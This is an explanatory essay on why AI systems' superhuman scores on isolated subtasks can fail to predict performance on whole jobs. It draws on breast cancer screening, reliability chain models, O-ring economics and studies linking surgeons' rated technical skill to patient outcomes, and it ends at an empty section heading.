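# When superhuman subtask scores fail to predict end-to-end competence

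## What a subtask score measures and what a whole job requires

A subtask score measures performance on one part of a job, tested in isolation and usually on prepared inputs. An end-to-end outcome is the result of the whole job, judged by the standard its user applies, such as a patient's recovery or a client's acceptance of the work. Many comparisons between artificial intelligence (AI) systems and human experts report subtask scores, but the people who buy or rely on the systems care about end-to-end outcomes. A system or a person can beat experts on every tested part of a job and still do the whole job worse.

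Breast cancer screening is a useful example because its steps are well documented. Staff must first obtain usable X-ray images, or mammograms, which in Germany's national programme means two views of each breast. A radiologist then looks for lesions and, where earlier scans exist, checks whether a suspicious mark is new or growing. In the German procedure described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, two radiologists read the images independently. If either finds the case suspicious, both meet a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman. At the sites in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the most experienced screening radiologist settles disagreements instead, with access to both earlier verdicts. If a woman is recalled, somebody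 has to tell her, she has to come back, and clinicians have to follow up with ultrasound, magnetic resonance imaging or other examinations until they have an answer.

McKinney, Godbole and colleagues (2020) reported in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* that an AI system outscored radiologists. The comparison covered the reading step, which meant judging how suspicious images that clinics had already taken looked. That judgement strongly informs the decision to recall a patient but does not settle it, and the score does not account for bad images, unread letters or missed appointments.

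A handover is the point where one step's output becomes the next step's input, whether people or systems carry out the steps. Suppose that an AI system correctly marks a small cancer, but the consensus conference receives only a number for the whole breast, looks in the wrong place and dismisses the alarm. The system read the image well and the radiologists competently judged what they saw, but the woman goes home with an undiagnosed cancer. This is a composition failure, meaning that the whole fails because of how the parts combine, and no isolated test of a part would show it. An appointment letter sent to an old address is not a composition failure, because one part of the job went wrong and a test of that part would have revealed it.

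### What "superhuman" depends on

A superhuman score means only that a system did better than a stated group of experts on a stated measure under stated test conditions. Without those details, "superhuman" means little, and *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls "super-human performance" a vague term.

The choice of experts and the information they may use can greatly change the comparison. Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO works through simulated medical cases by requesting information, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it identified the expected diagnosis in 83 percent of 304 complex cases. Physicians did so in 36 percent with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them, so the system's lead was either 47 or 61 points. On more typical emergency cases, its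 lead was 33 points, 80 percent against 47. These margins are all wide, and the task is much larger than reading one image. However, the comparison was with individual physicians rather than specialist teams, and the simulation ended at the diagnosis, before any treatment.

Whether a model outscores people also depends on the time and viewing conditions people are given. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people and 20 AI models on the same questions about images. People answered 66.9 percent correctly when they saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question only afterwards, and 81.0 percent when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Thirteen of the models beat the first score, but only six beat the second. Even the second score may understate human ability, because participants could not zoom in. On a benchmark about small details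 in large images, they scored at most 60.6 percent, compared with a previously published human score of 98.95 percent, though the published figure came from the full benchmark in its original format.

A subtask score also depends on the choice of measure. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that a reader leaves unflagged. A program that flagged every mammogram would have perfect sensitivity and beat every radiologist on that measure, but it would also send every healthy woman for more tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on MAI-DxO, acknowledged that it could not measure how often the system would find disease where there was none, because none of its cases involved a healthy patient.

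Published reports often leave these conditions out. Kang and colleagues audited 101 reports that introduced visual question answering benchmarks. Fifty-two gave no human score, and only one of the other 49 stated a time limit. Reporting standards have begun to address the problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how long the human participants had and how their test differed from the AI's. The omissions do not show that superhuman claims are false. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of such claims about the language models of its day, found that many comparisons favoured the systems, but added that nobody had shown humans to be better either.

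### Three senses of "predict"

To claim that a subtask score predicts performance on the whole job may mean any of three things:

- **The level carries over.** A system that gets 90 percent on the part gets about 90 percent on the whole.
- **The ranking carries over.** Of two systems, the one with the better score on the part does the better job.
- **The trend carries over.** Gains on the part bring equal gains on the whole.

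A subtask score can fail to predict performance on the whole job in one sense but still predict it in another. Three imaginary systems, A, B and C, score 80, 85 and 90 percent on the subtask. The table gives three possible results on the whole job.

| Whole jobs done well by A, B and C (percent) | Level | Ranking | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 55, 60 | fails | holds | holds |
| 50, 51, 52 | fails | holds | fails |
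| 83, 82, 91 | roughly holds | fails for A and B | fails between A and B |

Subtask scores can also rank systems from different makers wrongly even when each maker's gains on the subtask match its gains on the whole job. Suppose one company's product improves from 80 to 90 on the subtask and from 60 to 70 on the whole job, while a rival's improves from 85 to 95 on the subtask and from 50 to 60 on the whole job. Both products gain ten points on each measure, but a hospital that buys the one with the higher subtask score gets the one that does the whole job worse.

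The sense that matters depends on the decision. A buyer choosing between two products needs the ranking. Someone deciding whether to let a system work unsupervised needs the level. A forecaster extrapolating from last year's progress needs the trend.

Machine learning researchers routinely infer from a test score how a model will do on new data, but that inference holds only under certain conditions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the standard version as an inference about randomly sampled, previously unseen data. New mammograms from the same clinics, prepared in the same way, would fit that description. A screening programme also contains steps the test didn't cover, and errors at those steps can accumulate.

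Model rankings often carry over better, at least from one test to another. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 configurations of AI models with scores on each of twelve benchmarks, four of which stand in for paid work or tasks that need many steps. Every pair of benchmarks ranked the models in broadly similar order, with an average correlation of 0.79 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship). Part of this agreement arises because newer models tend to do better on most things. The single factor that best summarised the scores closely followed release date.

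Scores agree less consistently when the question is narrower. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested whether four popular common-sense benchmarks helped predict how 23 models would do on eight other tasks that require common sense, beyond what model size and general test performance already predicted. The benchmarks consistently improved predictions for two tasks, one about characters' false beliefs and one about the physical plausibility of stories, but were little use for sarcasm. All eight tasks were short multiple-choice tests, so the study concerns transfer between similar subtasks, which ought to be easier than transfer to a whole job.

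### Predictive validity and range restriction

Psychologists who study exams and hiring tests have long worked on this problem. They use the term predictive validity for how well a test score forecasts a later outcome that matters. They usually express it as the correlation between the two, which is how *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) defines it. This correlation is mainly evidence about ranking. In the table's first row it is perfect, although every system scores 30 points lower on the whole job than on the subtask.

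A correlation also depends on who takes the test. When everyone scores within a narrow band, the correlation weakens, even if the ability behind the score matters just as much. This effect is called range restriction, and it can be strong.

Suppose that a system's result on the whole job equals its subtask score minus 30 points, plus or minus the effect of everything else, which has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 points. If subtask scores across all systems have a standard deviation of 15 points, the correlation is

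15 / √(15² + 10²) ≈ 0.83.

Now keep only the leading systems, whose subtask scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. The correlation becomes

2 / √(2² + 10²) ≈ 0.20.

Each extra point on the subtask still brings one extra point on the whole job, on average, but the subtask score loses most of its ability to rank systems when they score close together. Suppose the other influences on the job follow a bell curve and are independent between systems. If two systems are 30 points apart on the subtask, the higher scorer does the better job about 98 percent of the time. If they are 2 points apart, the figure is about 56 percent.

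Zimmermann and colleagues demonstrated the effect with simulated applicants to a university course. Among all 1,000 applicants, the entrance test correlated 0.57 with success. Among the fifth whom the university would admit on combined test scores and school grades, the correlation was 0.37. Most of the drop came from the narrower range, and a small part came from the admission rule, which let good grades make up for a poor test. McManus, Dewberry and colleagues (2013) found a similar pattern in real data from six studies of British medical students, reported in *Construct-level predictive validity of educational attainment and intellectual aptitude tests*. Among admitted students, the average correlation between selection measures and later performance was 0.171. After correcting for range restriction, unreliable measurement and a ceiling on school grades, the researchers estimated an underlying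 correlation of 0.450 across all applicants.

McManus and colleagues imagine that every student admitted to medical school had the top grade in every school subject. Those grades could not correlate with performance there, but it would be a mistake to conclude that applicants with the lowest passing grades would do equally well.

AI benchmarks run into the same problem as models improve. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compared the gap between the first and fifth model on each of 60 benchmarks with the gap that chance alone could produce. On nearly half of them, the leaders had become hard to tell apart. On such a benchmark, a weak correlation between the leaders' scores and their performance at real work is poor evidence that the tested skill is irrelevant to the work. Conversely, a strong correlation across old and new models, like the one Zhu found,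 is little help to a buyer choosing between the two best models.

An exam designed for humans may not predict an AI system's other abilities as well as it predicts a person's. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can probably also hold a conversation with a client and remember it the next day, because these abilities tend to go together in people. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* argues that such exams are valid indicators for humans only because of these correlations. An AI system may have a different pattern of strengths, so the exam's predictive validity has to be measured again among AI systems.

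### Kinds of evidence

Theorists can work out how success on the parts would combine under given assumptions, but not whether the assumptions hold. Correlational studies, such as those of surgeons' skill, can show whether rankings on a subtask carry over to the whole job, but not why. In a reader study, radiologists, AI or both interpret a fixed set of images whose true diagnoses the researchers know, which isolates that one step precisely. Randomised experiments and clinical trials can show whether using a system caused a difference in results. Researchers can directly test AI agents, which are models that use tools over many steps to complete a task, on software task suites, whole projects and long tasks. Workplace records capture ordinary use, but with many causes mixed together. To find out which failure produced a gap between subtask scores and performance on the whole job, researchers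 need experiments that change one element at a time.

### Two readings of a gap

When a system beats experts on subtasks but does worse than they do on the whole job, one possible explanation is that it lacks an ability the job requires. In breast screening, this might be the ability to notice that a breast was badly positioned and ask for another image. A system that can't do this could still get a perfect score on a test that uses only images somebody has already checked.

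The other explanation is that the test and set-up misstate what the system could do. The subtask score may be too high, for instance because the system met the test questions during its training. Or the whole-job result may be too low, because the system had no access to earlier scans or because a strict grader rejected acceptable work. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the surrounding software and the amount of computation, and that these often differ from those in real products. Test conditions can also understate what people can do. The physicians who scored 22 percent had to work without reference books, which few doctors do in practice.

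A composition failure may occur because the system cannot use an earlier step's output, or because the workflow's designers did not pass it on.

One can tell the explanations apart by keeping the system fixed and changing the set-up. If access to earlier scans closes the gap, the set-up was at fault. If the gap remains after several serious attempts of this sort, a missing ability becomes the more likely cause, although a set-up that nobody has tried might still close it. Because that objection can always be raised, it deserves little weight unless its proponents can name the change they expect to help. Under either explanation, the gap matters to a hospital that already uses the system, because its patients get the set-up that the hospital has. If the set-up is at fault, a better one may close the gap with the same system, whereas a missing ability calls for a different system or for a person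 to take over that step.

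## How success on the parts combines into success on the whole

The simplest model of a job is a chain of steps, every one of which must go right. Suppose that a job has n steps and that a system succeeds at each with probability p. Suppose also that its errors are independent, so that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at any other neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting the whole job right is then

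p × p × … × p = p^n.

A system that succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time completes about 61 percent of fifty-step jobs without an error (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61). A system that succeeds 95 percent of the time completes about 36 percent of twenty-step jobs without an error (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). If the steps differ in difficulty, their success probabilities still multiply.

Engineers have long used this rule to work out how reliable a machine will be. A handbook from NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship systems command, traces it to the team behind the German V-1 missile in the Second World War. The rule applies only if the components fail independently and the first failure brings down the whole system, according to *Extreme value distributions*, part of an engineering handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

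If those conditions hold and each system is equally good at every step, the subtask score ranks systems correctly on jobs of a given length. It does not give the level, and it badly understates the trend. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the formula to find the number of steps, H, at which a system's success rate falls to a chosen level s:

H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p).

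For a success rate of 50 percent, H is about 34 steps at 98 percent accuracy, 69 at 99 percent and 693 at 99.9 percent. The last improvement adds less than a point to the subtask score and makes the manageable job ten times longer. (Some researchers who study long tasks use a similar model, with a constant risk of failure per minute instead of per step.)

Leading systems that score close together on a test can still differ widely on long jobs. On a 200-question test, systems that get 99 and 99.5 percent right differ by one question on average, which could easily be due to chance. If each step of a fifty-step job succeeded independently at those rates, the first system would finish about 61 percent of the jobs and the second about 78 percent.

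### When errors are not independent

Testers measure each subtask separately, so they can't tell from the scores whether errors on different subtasks are independent. Unless they assume independence, they can calculate only upper and lower bounds on the end-to-end success rate.

Take a hundred jobs of fifty steps each, and let each step fail in exactly one job. If the fifty errors fall in fifty different jobs, half the jobs survive. If they all fall in the same job, 99 survive. The chance of success can therefore be anything from 0.50 to 0.99. In general,

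max(0, 1 − sum of the error rates) ≤ P(whole job right) ≤ lowest single p.

The lower limit holds because the share of jobs with at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the steps' error rates, and it equals that sum only if no job has more than one error. The upper limit is the success rate of the least reliable step, since the whole job succeeds only when that step does. For twenty steps at 95 percent each, the limits are 0 and 95 percent, so the step scores alone barely narrow the possible success rate for the whole job.

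A system that makes fewer errors per step can still finish fewer jobs. If each job has 50 steps and any error makes it fail, a system that errs independently on 1 percent of steps finishes about 61 percent of jobs, while a system that errs on 2 percent of steps finishes 98 percent if all its errors fall in the same 2 percent of jobs.

Neither limit is likely in practice, but errors probably cluster somewhat because jobs differ in difficulty. Suppose a tenth of jobs are hard, with errors on 5.5 percent of steps, and the rest are easy, with errors on 0.5 percent. The average error rate is still 1 percent, but the system finishes about 71 percent of fifty-step jobs, ten percentage points more than the chain model predicts, because many of its errors fall in jobs that would have failed anyway.

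### An expert who repairs errors

Suppose a machine and an expert do the same fifty-step job. The machine errs on 1 percent of steps and never corrects its errors. The expert errs on 3 percent but fixes four in five of those errors, perhaps after noticing that two totals disagree or that a biopsy contradicts the scan. Assume again that errors are independent and that any error left at the end spoils the job.

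The expert leaves an error on 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 percent of steps. The chances of finishing the job correctly are therefore

machine: 0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

expert: (1 − 0.03 × 0.2)^50 = 0.994^50 ≈ 0.74.

The machine scores higher than the expert on every isolated step, 99 percent to 97, but does the whole job worse. The expert makes three times as many errors, an average of 1.5 per job against 0.5, but leaves only 0.3 uncorrected. A test of isolated steps misses this advantage because it records only the first answer, before a later result can expose the mistake.

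The expert's advantage depends on the repair rate, and up to a point it grows with the length of the job:

| Worker | Errors per step | Share repaired | Finishes 10 steps | Finishes 50 steps | Finishes 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1% | none | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| Expert | 3% | four in five | 94% | 74% | 30% |
| Less careful expert | 3% | half | 86% | 47% | 5% |
| Machine that checks its work | 1% | half | 95% | 78% | 37% |

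At these error rates, the expert has to repair more than two-thirds of their errors to beat the machine. If the machine repaired two-fifths of its own errors, it would match the original expert, even though its score on isolated steps would stay the same.

Checking can also do harm. If the expert wrongly "corrected" about 0.4 percent of the steps that were already right, the advantage would disappear. Some errors can't be fixed, or must be fixed quickly. Surgical researchers call it "failure to rescue" when a patient dies after a complication that staff might have treated.

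### The untested weak link

A test can also omit a whole step. Suppose a job has ten steps and a benchmark covers nine of them. A system scores 99.9 percent on each of the nine, but succeeds 30 percent of the time on the tenth, which nobody has tested. If errors are independent, it finishes 0.999^9 × 0.3 ≈ 30 percent of jobs. Perfecting the nine tested steps would add less than half a percentage point. Another system that scores only 97 percent on each of the nine, but 90 percent on the tenth, finishes 68 percent of jobs.

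Testing the tenth step does not help much if the benchmark's designers publish only an average. The first system's average over all ten steps is 93 percent. If it succeeded at each step 93 percent of the time, it would complete the whole task 48 percent of the time, well above the true rate of 30 percent.

The economist Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a theory of production on this kind of multiplication. The name refers to the O-rings, components whose malfunction in the cold led to the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. Leaving out capital, Kremer's production function is

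expected output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × nB,

where n is the number of tasks and B is output per worker when everybody performs perfectly. Each q is the share of the product's maximum value that it keeps, on average, after a worker has done that task. A q of 0.95 could describe a worker who ruins one product in twenty, or one who always leaves a slight flaw that takes 5 percent off the price. The model therefore covers poor quality as well as outright failure.

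If quality halves in each of two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, output falls by 75 percent, and so does the value of doing any other task slightly better. By the same reasoning, progress on a benchmark helps a user little while a step it doesn't test remains weak.

Kremer also points out that dividing a task more finely does not create new mistakes. One can count a waiter's work as one task with a q of 0.97, or as order-taking, serving and payment, each with a q of about 0.99, and the result is the same. Anyone who applies the chain model therefore has to measure p for the same steps they count. A 97 percent score for the waiter's whole job already covers all three parts, so it would be wrong to cube it.

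Kremer's evidence is a set of broad economic patterns. For example, secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks, which makes sense if a secretary's mistake costs more when the bankers' work is worth more. Kremer acknowledges that each pattern could have other causes. The patterns make it plausible that quality multiplies in many businesses, but they do not test whether success rates measured on separate steps multiply to give the success rate of the whole job.

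Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the theory to machines that take over some of a worker's tasks. Their worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks, so automating one leaves more time for the others. aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, goes through the simple case in which quality is proportional to time. Let q be the worker's original quality on each of n tasks, and let a machine with quality θ take over k of them. The worker's quality on the remaining tasks rises by a factor of n/(n − k), so total output rises if

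θ^k × (n/(n − k))^(n − k) > q^k.

With ten tasks and one automated, the machine needs only 39 percent of the worker's quality on that task to raise output. So a machine that does the task worse than the worker can still improve the whole job, the reverse of the repair example. But the 39 percent figure assumes that 11 percent more time makes work 11 percent better, which can't be true of a worker who already gets nearly everything right. The real threshold is probably much higher.

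Gans and Goldfarb conclude that common indices of jobs' "exposure" to AI, which add up the risk of automation task by task, overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another. They argue that forecasters should look at the bottlenecks instead.

### Time saved

Success rates multiply along a chain, but the times that the steps take add up. If a system makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

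1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. A system that does half of a job instantly can at most double the speed of the whole. One that does 90 percent of the job ten times faster speeds up the whole about 5.3 times, and doing that 90 percent instantly would make the whole job only ten times faster. If someone also has to spend 15 percent of the original working time reviewing the output, that factor of ten falls to four.

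Amdahl's law predicts how long a job would take if part of it were sped up and the rest stayed the same. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that people would do the last 10 percent of a job if AI automated the other 90. Gans points out that this remainder may grow or change. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents might spend that time on strategy, giving the client better work without shortening the lawyer's day.

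### Clean inputs and a system's own outputs

Testers usually give each step a clean input that somebody has prepared. In a real job, the step receives whatever the previous step produced. The two resulting scores are different conditional probabilities, meaning probabilities given that some condition holds:

clean-input score = P(step i right | reference input)

own-input score = P(step i right | the system's own output from step i − 1)

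Suppose that a program first finds the suspicious area on a mammogram and then judges whether the area is cancerous. It finds the right area 90 percent of the time. Its judgement is right 95 percent of the time on areas that experts have marked, but only 20 percent of the time when the area is wrong. The own-input score for the second step is then

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.875.

The clean-input score of 95 percent overestimates end-to-end success by 7.5 points. Multiplying the two test scores gives 85.5 percent, which is slightly too low because the program sometimes reaches the right verdict after an early mistake.

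For a job in which every step must go right, there is an exact rule that needs no assumption about independence:

P(all right) = P(1 right) × P(2 right | 1 right) × P(3 right | 1 and 2 right) × …

However, clean-input scores are the wrong numbers to put into it. A correct output from step 1 may still differ from the reference input in format or wording, which may confuse the system at step 2. But jobs that get through the early steps without an error tend to be easier, which makes success at later steps more likely. Only running the whole job can show which effect is larger.

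Tests of agents that operate websites and phone apps contain some errors that raise scores and others that lower them. In a common "offline" test, the agent receives a screenshot from a recorded session, along with the correct actions so far, and has to choose the next action. The correct history helps the agent, but the scorer accepts only the recorded action, even when another button would have worked just as well.

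Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, identify this second problem as a reason offline step scores only weakly predict success on live tasks during training. The problem can make an agent look much less capable than it is. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) cites an agent that completed 12 percent of tasks when it had to match the recordings and 36 percent when people judged it on live websites.

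Subtask scores sometimes predict how agents rank on whole tasks better than they predict how often those agents succeed. *UItron* (2025) compared several agents on offline tests and found that those with better step scores also tended to complete more tasks, and that the agents differed much more on whole tasks than on single steps. The chain model predicts this pattern, but the test counted a task as a success only if every step matched the recording. The scoring rule therefore built in one of the model's assumptions, that any error makes the whole task fail.

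Yang and colleagues' own results are more informative because they include live tasks. Their training method improved step scores, and the trained models also completed more whole tasks. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks on Android phones, two of their models gained 15.6 and 12.2 points over the models they started from. They also found that penalizing a model for drifting far from its starting point during training made offline scores better predictors of live success. One likely reason is that an agent that drifts reaches screens the recordings do not cover.

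A model's accuracy on a step can depend on the earlier steps as well as the latest input. Sinha and colleagues found that models were more likely to make errors when the record already contained some, except for models that reason before they answer. For the affected models, a step score measured on an error-free record overestimates accuracy once mistakes have occurred.

### Where the chain model misleads

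In the chain model, any error makes the whole job fail, which is often too strict. A misspelt word in an internal memo may not matter, though a misplaced decimal point in a prescription might. If only one in five of the machine's errors matters to the user, the machine delivers acceptable work on about 90 percent of fifty-step jobs (0.998^50) instead of 61 percent.

Partial credit changes the result even more. Suppose a grader checks fifty items, one for each step, and reports the share that are right. The average rubric score is 99 percent no matter how the errors cluster. The full-pass rate, which counts only jobs with all fifty items right, could be 50 percent or 99 percent depending on the clustering. Whether scores on the parts predict performance on the whole can therefore depend entirely on how the whole is graded.

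Many workflows also have backups. If a system works as long as at least one component does, the probabilities of failure multiply instead of the probabilities of success. In breast screening with two independent readers who each miss 20 percent of cancers, both would miss only 4 percent. Real readers do worse if both tend to miss the same faint cancers, and a second reader also adds false alarms. A spare kept off until it is needed can help even more than one that runs all the time. NIST gives the example of a space probe whose computer has a 45 percent chance of surviving a two-year mission. Adding an identical computer on standby raises the chance that the probe still has a working computer to 81 percent.

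Repeated attempts can have a similar effect. If a system completes the whole job with probability P, the attempts are independent and a perfect checker recognises a correct result, the chance of at least one success in r attempts is

1 − (1 − P)^r.

A machine that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes 61 percent of fifty-step jobs. If its attempts are independent and a reliable check can identify a success, it would succeed 94 percent of the time with three attempts and more than 99.8 percent with seven, which is higher than its success rate on a single step. Software with good tests and mathematics with computer-checked proofs come close to these conditions. Surgery does not, because a surgeon cannot repeat an operation from the same starting point and keep the best result.

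Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show that when checking is quick, it can make sense to give AI even a step it does badly. In their example, three steps take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time, and an AI system succeeds at them 95, 30 and 90 percent of the time. It gets all three right in 25.65 percent of attempts. But a person can prompt it and check the final result in 4 units, so repeating the chain until it succeeds takes an average of 4 / 0.2565, or about 15.6 units. Choosing the faster option for each step separately would leave the first two steps with the person and take 35.4 units.

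The order of the steps matters too. In another of their examples, the AI succeeds 70 percent of the time at two steps of a job and 30 percent of the time at the other two. If the two easier steps are next to each other, the cheapest plan is to give both to the AI and check the result once. If the harder steps separate them, the cheapest plan is to use no AI, even though its success rate at each step is the same.

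These calculations assume that attempts are independent and that the person checking always recognises success. Demirer and colleagues have some data supporting their model's prediction that AI use tends to occur in runs of adjacent steps. Those data show where people use AI but do not test how often retries work.

An imperfect checker sets a limit on what repetition can achieve. Let the checker accept a share a of good outputs and a share b of bad ones, and let the system try again until the checker accepts something. The share of accepted outputs that are good is

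P × a / (P × a + (1 − P) × b).

For the machine with a 61 percent success rate, a checker that accepts 95 percent of good outputs and 5 percent of bad ones raises the final success rate to about 97 percent. If the checker instead accepts half of the bad outputs, the final rate is only 74 percent, however many attempts the machine makes.

Taking the most common of several answers can help even where no checker exists. Some improvement is expected if errors are independent. For example, if three independent attempts are each right 61 percent of the time, at least two are right about 66 percent of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) therefore makes too strong an argument when it treats such gains as evidence against the model of independent errors, on the grounds that repeated attempts would produce repeated failures if errors built up uniformly.

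The paper usefully distinguishes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, which repetition can remove, from errors that come from a gap in the system's knowledge, which recur every time. If a system lacks a fact it needs for a fifth of its jobs, even unlimited attempts and a perfect checker cannot raise its success rate above 80 percent.

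## Whether surgeons' technical skill scores predict patients' outcomes

Surgery is a good place to check these models against real results, because researchers can compare scores for one part of the job with patients' outcomes. Surgeons have scales for rating how well a colleague handles tissue and instruments, and hospitals record what happens to the patients afterwards.

The simplest tests of surgical skill take place on a bench. Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery, an American training and testing programme, includes timed tasks such as moving small pegs, cutting gauze and tying knots inside a box. The box imitates laparoscopic surgery, in which surgeons operate through small cuts with a camera and long instruments. Virtual-reality simulators imitate it on a screen. Some tests come closer to real surgery. In *The impact of a fundamentals of laparoscopic surgery and virtual reality training*,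 39 novices removed gallbladders from pig organs before and after practising, and an expert rated the videos without knowing how each novice had trained.

The most common scale for rating real operations is the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS). Raters give a score from 1 to 5 for each of several qualities, including respect for tissue, economy of movement, instrument handling and the flow of the operation. *Development and application of quality assurance methods for interventions* describes a version from a trial of oesophageal cancer surgery. In that version, a 3 for respect for tissue means careful handling with occasional accidental damage. Of the 96 ratings for that quality, 57 were 3s and 29 were 4s. With scores this close together, range restriction may weaken any correlation with outcomes.

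In the most careful studies, surgeons submit videos of their operations, and several peers rate the surgeons' skill without knowing who is operating. These ratings cover more of the job than a bench test does, but they are still subtask scores because they leave out whether the patient needed the operation and how well staff cared for the patient afterwards.

### From the simulator to the operating room

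In *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance* (2002), Seymour, Gallagher and colleagues tested whether simulator practice makes trainee surgeons better at real operations. They randomly assigned eight of 16 trainees to practise an exercise with no anatomy in it. The trainee held a sphere inside a virtual cube with one instrument and touched it with an electrosurgical tool in the other hand. The eight practised until they matched, twice in a row, a standard set by four experienced surgeons, which took three to eight sessions of about an hour.

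Each of the 16 trainees then removed a patient's gallbladder under a surgeon's supervision. Two raters watched the videos and noted in each minute whether any of eight defined errors occurred. Neither the supervisor nor the raters knew which trainees had practised on the simulator. Trainees who had used it made an average of 1.19 errors per operation, and the others made 7.38. The supervisor had to take over six times, always from trainees without simulator practice. The simulator group also worked 29 percent faster, but with so few trainees that difference could have been due to chance.

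The raters scored only the stage in which the trainee cuts the gallbladder away from the liver. They did not score the earlier stage of finding and cutting the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the body, where mistaking one structure for another can cause serious injury. Seymour and colleagues also did not check whether the errors they counted harmed anyone. Their trial is good evidence that gains on a simulator carry over to a larger part of the job, but it does not show whether simulator scores rank surgeons correctly, because everyone in the simulator group trained to the same standard.

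Later trials mostly had similar results for performance during the operation. Dawe, Pena and colleagues (2014) reviewed 27 randomised trials and seven other comparisons in *Systematic review of skills transfer after surgical simulation-based training*. They found strong evidence that trainees who reached proficiency on a simulator did better with patients than trainees who had not used one.

There is much less evidence that simulator practice benefits patients. *The impact of surgical simulation on patient outcomes* (Meling and Meling, 2020) reviewed 19 randomised trials, 13 of which found that simulator practice significantly improved some measure of performance. Only four of those 13 also recorded patient outcomes such as complications, and three of the four found no effect. In the fourth, a trial of hernia repair with 50 trainees, those who had practised on a simulator worked faster and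 made fewer errors, and their patients had fewer complications and overnight stays. But three months later, the two groups' patients had similar rates of groin pain and recurring hernias.

The three negative results are weak evidence that simulator practice does not help patients, because the median trial in the review enrolled 22 operators, too few to detect a modest fall in complications. *The value of simulation for training general surgery novices in robotic surgery* (Howard, Makki and colleagues, 2025) found signs of reduced operating time, cost and blood loss, but still limited evidence about patient outcomes.

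The newest figure comes from an April 2026 review, which found a correlation of 0.717 between performance on robotic surgery simulators and performance in the operating room (summarised in Verma, 2026, *Systematic Review Reveals Virtual Proficiency Predicts Robotic Surgical Success*). Simulator scores would then account for about half of the variation in operating performance (0.717² ≈ 0.51). That makes them useful for deciding who needs more practice, though a good score does not guarantee a good operation.

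### From the operation to the patient

In *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (2013), Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues asked each of 20 weight-loss surgeons in Michigan for one video of a gastric bypass, an operation that shrinks the stomach and reroutes the intestine. At least ten peers rated each video, and the surgeons' average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8 out of 5. The researchers compared these ratings with results for 10,343 patients, adjusting for how risky each patient's operation was.

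A similar study followed in Illinois, where 17 surgeons submitted videos of a right hemicolectomy, which removes part of the large bowel. At least ten peers and two specialists rated each video, and the researchers looked at the surgeons' results for 1,120 bowel removals (colectomies) of all kinds. The table compares the lowest-rated and highest-rated quarters of surgeons in each study.

| Patients affected (percent) | Bypass, lowest-rated | Bypass, highest-rated | Colectomy, lowest-rated | Colectomy, highest-rated |
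|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any complication | 14.5 | 5.2 | 20.6 | 15.5 |
| Another operation | 3.4 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| Readmission | 6.3 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| Death | 0.26 | 0.05 | 3.3 | 3.0 |

All these differences favour the highly rated surgeons, although the Illinois differences in readmission and death could easily be due to chance. The four lowest-rated Illinois surgeons performed only 26 of the colectomies between them, so their figures depend heavily on a statistical model that pulls the rates of surgeons with few patients towards the average.

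*Association between Surgical Technical Skills and Clinical Outcomes* (Woods, Liberman and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of both studies with those of others. Across six studies, the odds of a complication after highly rated surgery were 0.37 times the odds after poorly rated surgery (95 percent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.66). None of the reviewed studies found that patients did worse with more skilled surgeons.

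Some of their other figures look more certain than they are. For bleeding, they give an odds ratio of 0.66 with a confidence interval of only 0.65 to 0.68, based on two studies. Their method estimates uncertainty partly from how much the studies disagree, so the interval can be far too narrow when two studies happen to agree.

*The association between video-based assessment of intraoperative technical performance and patient outcomes* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from 11 studies. Better ratings were associated with fewer complications in six of the seven studies that examined this link, but with fewer readmissions in only one of four. Five of the eight studies of short-term outcomes had a high risk of bias.

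### Where the link weakens

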